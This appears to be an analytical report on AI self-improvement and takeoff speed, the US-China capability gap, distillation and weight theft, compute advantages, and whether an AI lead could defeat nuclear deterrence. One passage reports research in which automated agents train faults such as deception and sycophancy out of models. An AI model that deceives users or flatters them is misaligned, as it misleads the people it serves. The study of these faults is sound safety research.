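Several groups have estimated r from historical data by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli collects their results. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision, Erdil and colleagues (2024) used data on chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) used data on both language models and computer vision. Tadepalli's own estimate relies mainly on the falling cost of running language models.

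| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

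Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. The central estimates may also be too high. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, but experimental compute was also growing and presumably contributed to progress. If compute made up half of research effort and grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, Tadepalli's central estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9.

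Tadepalli also objects to treating all research labour as interchangeable. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems do per chip on the tasks they can perform, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can perform at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

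He measures capability by the length of software and research tasks that AI models can complete half the time. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work left to people. After subtracting the improvement due to growing compute, he finds that capability improves more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. When he varies all the inputs within their plausible ranges, efficiency improves fast enough for an explosion in 56% of simulations, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns against reading the last figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could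 make it more likely.

Cunningham and eight other economists and AI researchers calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Reaching 15% per point would take a more than ninefold gain.

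They call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the benefit per point appears to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the most recent steps. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### What laboratories measured in 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures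 the quantity of code, not its quality.

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had helped.

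Controlled tests avoid that problem but cover narrower work. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Speeding up training code is a large part of what the feedback loop requires, and AI systems are already far better at it than people. But the task has a fixed goal and a score that the model can check in minutes.

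In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

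Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something similar on ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train each fault out of a small model. Their best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and were given up to eight hours each. The comparison somewhat favoured the agents, because each person got only one attempt. Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten faults.

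### Why faster coding need not mean equally fast research

Epoch AI divides the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each by how far current AI automates it. Writing code is only part of the list. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The team then needs 65% of the time it used to, so it works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the team would work less than 1.7 times as fast. Some of the remaining work also grows, because people have to review what AI systems write. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if reviewers cannot keep up.

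Another remaining task is deciding what is worth trying, which researchers call taste. The evidence on how well AI does this is mixed. Anthropic took 129 work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done at that point. A separate AI judge, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The models improved, but the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

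Models do worse at judging whole projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked them to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors better than guessing. Newer models did not beat that score. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) found two recent models close to chance and one below it.

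*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well AI systems propose research projects. AI agents read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers published in those areas in 2026. The agents were better at finding the topics that people went on to study than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing who had written it gave the lowest ratings to proposals that no human paper resembled, which suggests that these were not good ideas that people had missed.

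Poor judgment about which research directions to pursue would not necessarily stop AI systems from speeding up AI research. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If people spent all their time choosing directions while AI systems did everything else, each person could direct far more research than before. This seems right for work where a test that uses little compute soon reveals a bad idea. But when each test uses a large share of a company's chips, poor judgment makes the shortage of compute worse because each bad choice wastes so much of it.

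Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He sees results that outsiders do not, and he was using the observation to argue for slowing his own industry down. But he was describing an overall impression, and a few months of faster progress could come from either a one-off jump or self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, published the same month, points to a one-off jump, though it averages over more than a year and would barely register a change that began in the summer.

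### Forecasts of takeoff length

Gan's 18-month takeoff, in which half of the progress happens in the last three months, comes from the AI Futures Project. If progress is measured in doublings of software efficiency, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 as before, the growth equation implies that this takeoff consists of about 23 doublings, a gain of roughly ten million times, and that the first doubling takes about ten weeks. At the usual estimate of threefold progress a year, efficiency now doubles about every seven and a half months. The scenario therefore requires research to start out about three times as fast as the current trend, and a great deal of room for improvement. By comparison, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for between 2012 and 2023 amount to fewer than 13 doublings.

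A stronger feedback loop would require fewer doublings. With λ = 0.8, r is 2, and the same 18 months consist of about 12 doublings, the first taking four and a half months. An r of 2 is within most of the ranges in the table but above every central estimate. So 18 months is possible on the published evidence, but it requires fairly favourable assumptions, including that the need to run experiments does not slow the research.

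Davidson and Houlden simulated the loop from the point of full automation. They thought it would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten. Other forecasters expected less. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the 2026 measurements were available.

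Some widely quoted forecasts are about when takeoff starts, not how long it lasts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Either a fast or a slow takeoff could follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, but they mean technology in general, including fields where slow physical experiments limit the pace of progress.

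One breakdown of recent AI progress estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, that better training methods have made that compute about three times as effective each year, and that improvements made after the initial training have added perhaps another factor of three a year. An agreement that froze the size of training runs would remove the first factor. The other two would together still produce about a ninefold gain each year if they continued unchanged. They might shrink, because some software gains depend on growing compute, or they might grow as AI systems took over the research.

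## Whether a lead of a few months grows or closes

Faster research helps both the leading country and the one behind, so a short takeoff does not by itself lengthen the lead measured in months. But because progress accelerates, a follower that stays six months behind can fall much further behind in what its AI systems can do, unless it copies the leader fast enough to make up the difference.

### A constant lag and a widening gap

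Gan measures capability, F, on an index that stands at 0 when AI automates machine-learning engineering and at 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of progress is:

speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here K is installed compute and x is the share used for capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 and AI systems get better at doing the work. With ε = 1/2, a developer that quadruples its research compute only doubles its speed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so (x × K)^ε doubles every year. By the end of an 18-month takeoff, progress is about 28 times as fast as at the start.

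Under these assumptions, capability after t months at full speed is:

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

Suppose a follower repeats this path exactly six months later. When the leader is at 0, the follower is at about −0.06, just short of automating machine-learning engineering. The leader reaches 1 after 18 months. By then the follower is where the leader was at month 12, which is 0.29 according to the equation. The lag is still six months, but the gap in capability has grown from 0.06 to 0.71. At its final speed, the leader could cover the original gap of 0.06 in about five days.

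The gap widens only because progress accelerates. If progress were steady, a six-month lag would always mean the same difference in capability. The index also has no natural unit, so a gap twelve times as wide doesn't necessarily bring twelve times the economic or military advantage.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The follower in this example does all its own research. Real followers also copy, and Gan adds diffusion with a second term:

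follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀, and treat a as constant. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting G to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

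T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀/a

When the leader halts, u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research. If u is large, catching up takes much longer than one would expect from the lead in months, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer and must make the remaining progress through its own research.

If a follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with u = 3.9 and δ = 13.2% a month, T* is 12 months, since the natural logarithm of 4.9 is 1.59. The follower closes about 70% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

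Gan took the targets of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. In the full model, where the follower's own research also accelerates, these targets imply that the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion.

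The 81% is inferred from the two estimates and the form of the equations rather than measured, and it is sensitive to both. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. The 12-month catch-up time was itself an assumption put into the model. The model therefore explains how a six-month lead could give a halted leader a year, but it is not independent evidence that it would.

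Even a full year's lead may be much too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks from superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because the American lead is far shorter than that.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it moves at a constant speed ν, the gap tends towards (ν − a)/δ, and the follower never overtakes as long as ν is at least a. In Gan's calibration, the leader can stay in front by spending just 0.86% of its compute on research, but its lead would be so small that it would have almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

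Copying helps a follower much less when the leader keeps going at full speed. The table shows each country's position on the capability index, calculated from the model's equations.

| Months since the leader reached 0 | Leader | Follower on the same path six months later | Follower in Gan's calibration, with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
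| 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The follower that copies ends about five months behind. Diffusion has cut its lag by a month, but the capability gap is still eleven times as wide as at the start.

### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so most comparisons use released ones. They usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models. The strongest open-weight model is currently Chinese, so these comparisons give a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China.

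*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly released closed model reached a given score and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so part of the lag reflects the difference between open and closed models.

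Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November, that American laboratories lead by six to nine months.

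These comparisons leave out the best unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the gap between released models.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) expected the American advantage in compute to reinforce itself and the gap in capability to widen. Released AI models show little sign of that so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out with a shorter lag than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI found a four-month lag, equivalent to 8 points on its capabilities index, and another of its estimates equates three months with about 7 points, so a month of lag is worth roughly two points in both. But this is weak evidence against a lead that grows during takeoff, because in the model the gap grows by only about 0.04 in the first six months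 and most of the widening comes in the last three months.

### Distillation and stolen weights

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leader can restrict access to those outputs by monitoring its customers or by keeping its best model for internal use. Anthropic presents two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens export controls, disrupts distillation and keeps its advantage. In the other, it does neither and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, so its account of how much they matter deserves some caution.

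The American campaign against distillation intensified in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes action by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, along with stronger defences at Anthropic. Few notable Chinese models appeared for two months, which some took as proof that Chinese developers depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 treats as a counterexample. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 on one widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The release is good evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is all distillation, but it does not show how much distillation contributes, since Moonshot could have trained on outputs that it or others had collected before the defences improved.

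*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes measures in November against three American inputs to Chinese AI: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and model outputs. Parekh says the American lead has grown from between three and six months to nine months. The measures are too recent for released models to confirm the longer lead.

In Gan's calibration, restricting copying lengthens a lead more than restricting chips. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for export controls, raises it to only 13.3. But the follower in this calibration makes most of its progress by copying, so the ranking could reverse for a country that does more of its own research.

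The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them gets the finished model. Theft could therefore close a lead of any length in a day, while gradual diffusion closes only part of it each month. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis from Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could steal it overnight, and says that leading laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state. For the same reason, AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while working urgently on security could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman than racing would.

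### The advantage in compute

A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it and to do further research. Parrack argues that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, a lead of several years, and that this matters more than its lead of a few months in research. The United States could therefore slow its leading AI research for safety without losing its main advantage.

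More compute lets a developer run more AI researchers and more experiments, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems are equally capable. This fits the exponent of 1/2 that Gan assumes, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. The American laboratory could use part of its compute to keep up with its rival's research and the rest for safety and security. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

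RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one. Wang puts the ratio at about seven to one.

The gap between individual sites is also large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They combined Huawei's chip sales with the site's power capacity, which they estimated from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Of the other Chinese sites Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei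 Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

The gap in compute weakens one part of Gan's calibration, in which the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. That is the pace that 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. A country with a ninth of the leader's compute would manage a third of the pace. In versions where the follower does that much of its own research and copies less, it catches a halted leader in roughly eight or nine months. A laboratory with 1/3.5 of its rival's compute would manage about 53% of the pace and catch up in six or seven months. So if Parrack's figures are right, a halted leader would probably keep its lead for less than a year.

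### Three objections to relying on compute

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute in a single project while the United States could not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports this worry, arguing that concentrated compute matters rather than national totals. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a project that used all of China's. Under the square-root rule, each company's research would be about a third faster than the Chinese project's.

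Pooling compute for research would, however, leave China with less for other uses. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research, one American laboratory could match it and the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. If five laboratories matched it, the ratio would fall to 13. China would also have trouble bringing the chips together. CSIS thought China had enough chips for training runs on the scale of the leading American ones, but that was when the largest cluster had around 100,000 chips. Three sites the size of Horinger would now add up to only about a fifth of Colossus 2. But pooling would help more with experiments, which can run at separate sites, than with one enormous training run.

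Export controls might also fail while the United States was moving slowly. China's own production would not close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028 would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

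Sales of finished chips are a bigger risk. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if China could buy three million Nvidia H200s in 2026, it would gain computing power that its own chipmakers could not supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The American advantage in compute therefore depends partly on export policy, which a later government could change.

The remaining objection is that the United States might slow down too much and accidentally let China pull ahead. This is plausible because estimates of the current gap range from two to ten months. Parrack's case suggests that the United States could catch up. With research 1.9 times as fast, an American laboratory would regain about 0.9 months for every month it worked, and make up a three-month deficit in just over three months.

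That answer is convincing only early in takeoff. The 1.9-fold advantage assumes equally capable AI, but a country that had pulled ahead would have better AI researchers. In the model, a lead of 0.28 on the index makes research 1.9 times as productive, which cancels the advantage in compute. That lead is equivalent to nearly a year when the rival is at 0, but only five weeks when the leading country is reaching 1.

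### When a lead compounds

Unequal compute can create a lead even between countries that start level. Suppose neither country copies the other, and one does research 1.9 times as fast as the other at equal capability. If the faster country completes takeoff in 18 months, the slower one would take about 26 months according to the model's equations. The faster country would finish about eight months ahead, and the gap in capability when it finished would be very large.

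Diffusion limits how far the lead can grow. If the leader moves at a steady speed and the follower closes a share δ of the gap each month, the lag in months cannot settle above 1/δ, however much compute the leader has. At 10.6% a month, the limit is about nine months. It rises to about 19 months if better security halves the rate of copying, and disappears if copying stops. The limit applies to the lag in months, so the gap in capability can still widen as takeoff accelerates.

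A lead shrinks most reliably when the leader slows or stops and the follower can see its methods, or when the follower steals the leader's best model and has enough chips to use it. A lead compounds when the leader has more compute, keeps accelerating and keeps its work secret. A covert project under an agreement would meet only some of the conditions for compounding. It would have few chips, but it could learn from everything its rivals published. Those rivals could not copy its work until they discovered the project, and they would make no progress if the agreement had paused their own research.

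## Whether an AI lead would mean lasting dominance over a nuclear-armed rival

A country with a large AI lead could probably win most conventional wars. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when American military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and proved decisive against the world's fourth-largest army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both have them.

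Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two kinds of dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its rivals in most disputes while nuclear deterrence still held. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy. The objection to compute agreements holds only if an AI lead would bring a strategic monopoly, because a rival that can still retaliate can punish a breach. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that the advantage would have to come suddenly. If AI spread gradually through many economies, as industrial technology did, the country that developed it first would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

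Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described to 80,000 Hours three ways to defeat nuclear deterrence: destroying a rival's weapons before it can use them, disabling the networks that carry its leaders' orders, and intercepting its missiles. A country might also outgrow its rival while leaving the rival's weapons alone.

### Destroying a rival's nuclear forces

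The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that no AI, from current models to superintelligence, will free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons almost simultaneously. That takes thousands of steps, any of which could fail, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

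The defender can also hinder the attacker by building decoys, dispersing its forces and moving some of them at random. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy would not go that far, but he and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion. They expect AI to help find mobile launchers, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. But many countermeasures, such as netting over roads and faster launchers, are cheap and need no advanced AI.

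Defenders do not always adapt in time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force at once.

### What a 95% effective strike leaves

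*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the published summary of the interview, argues that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes, because the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage. If the rival had 600 warheads, an average of 30 would survive. The table shows how much more effective the strike would have to be, assuming that each warhead had the same, independent chance of being destroyed.

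| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 30 | About 4 in 100 trillion |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.98% | 0.12 | 89% |

Real failures would be correlated, since many warheads share a submarine and one faulty assumption could spoil the whole attack. In the extreme case, "95% effective" could mean a 95% chance of destroying every warhead and a 5% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be 30, but the attacker would have a 95% chance of escaping retaliation.

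This difference matters a great deal to a government weighing the gamble. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the loss from the strike itself. If each warhead has a 5% chance of surviving, independently of the others, π is almost zero and no realistic value placed on dominance would justify striking. If the warheads instead all survive or are all destroyed together, with the same 5% chance of survival, π is 0.95. Ignoring I, dominance then has to be worth only a nineteenth of D. The formula therefore does not rule out a first strike by a government that values dominance very highly and trusts its estimate of π.

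Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any government could trust such an estimate. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. *Strategic Preemption* says that a race to AGI differs from a nuclear standoff because the loser would have no second strike. But this claim assumes that the winner would dominate in every field, which is the point in dispute.

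Strategists also disagree about whether a first strike has to be perfect. Most academic theorists think destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Believers in damage limitation might see value in an AI system that raised the share of an arsenal a first strike could destroy from 50% to 95%. It might at least make their threats more credible in a crisis. How much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement.

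### Missile defence

An attacker would not need a perfect first strike if it could shoot down the warheads that survived. If 30 warheads survived and the attacker's defences had a 90% chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 4%. If the defences stopped each warhead 99% of the time, that chance would rise to 74%, which would still leave a one in four risk of at least one nuclear explosion on the attacker's territory.

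Current missile defences are far from being able to stop a large nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Decoys usually cost much less than the interceptors fired at them. Defences on this scale also take years to build and are hard to hide, which gives a rival time to add missiles or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon gives the example of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly because it was worried about American missile defence.

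Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the high cost of missile defence is the main thing protecting deterrence, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI does most of the design, testing and paperwork for one side, its interceptors might cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The rival could no longer restore deterrence by building more missiles, because each would cost more than the interceptor that stopped it.

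Pimpale's own figures support a weaker conclusion. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, but the example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and even that looks hard to reach. At the two space-launch companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending, so eliminating both would make products two to three times cheaper. The rest would have to come from production, although Pimpale expects larger savings on military contracts, where security rules and documentation raise costs. If the two sides' costs were about equal, the outcome would depend on which could spend more, and a leader whose economy had outgrown its rival's might still win.

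### Command networks

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks both the most plausible route and the most uncertain. A state that cannot destroy its rival's weapons might be able to stop or delay the orders to launch them. He thinks that vulnerabilities almost certainly exist and that AI could help find them.

But states design these networks to survive attack. The American network has more than 150 component systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. An attacker cannot test its methods on the real network without risking discovery, and the rival might mistake the test for the start of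 a nuclear attack.

Fearon adds that the effects of a cyberattack would probably be temporary. The attacker would have to use the delay to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government, so a cyberattack could only supplement a first strike. He also expects countries to respond to better AI by disconnecting more of their nuclear systems from outside networks.

### Methods that nobody has foreseen

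These arguments cover only known methods. A superintelligence might find others that are hard to foresee now, as nuclear weapons would have been in 1900. Fearon calls this kind of reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if critics may credit AI with any power that physics allows, no policy can protect against it, and the only rational response would be to destroy all advanced AI research everywhere at once. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because no government, including one's own, could be trusted with them.

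Fearon also suggests limits that would apply to any intelligence. It could not break the laws of physics, predict a general's private coin toss, or forecast the exact outcome of a war that depends on countless hidden details. Putting its ideas for new weapons into use would still take factories, supplies and people willing to change how they work. Fearon makes a large exception for AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He has no answer to that, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from the most pressing problem.

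Fearon is right that an unspecified power cannot guide policy, but that does not make unforeseen methods unlikely. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the most important scientific disruptions came as surprises. They also ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in submarine detection ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old rate. The last of the twelve new submarines the United States is building would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but detection science would already be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's planners could expect when it retires.

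Winter-Levy argues that whether deterrence survives such acceleration depends on whether threatened states can adapt as fast as AI turns into military power. They would see a rival covering an ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, but they might get no warning if it became better at analyzing data it already collects. This difference matters for a compute agreement because a secret project could pursue advances in software and analysis more easily than a large military build-up. Both Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion.

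Secrecy would also create a problem for the attacker. A method that nobody had foreseen would be untested in war, so a government would have to risk its cities on an AI system's prediction that it would work. The government might trust a system with a long record of being right, but a takeoff lasting a few months would leave little time to build up that record.

### Growth without war

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger:

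Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is initial output, k is a constant and t is time. Suppose one bloc produces 60% of the world's output and initially grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world initially grows at 4%. Under the equation, the bloc's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half. Its output would become infinite soon afterwards, so the equation must break down, but the larger economy could be far ahead by then.

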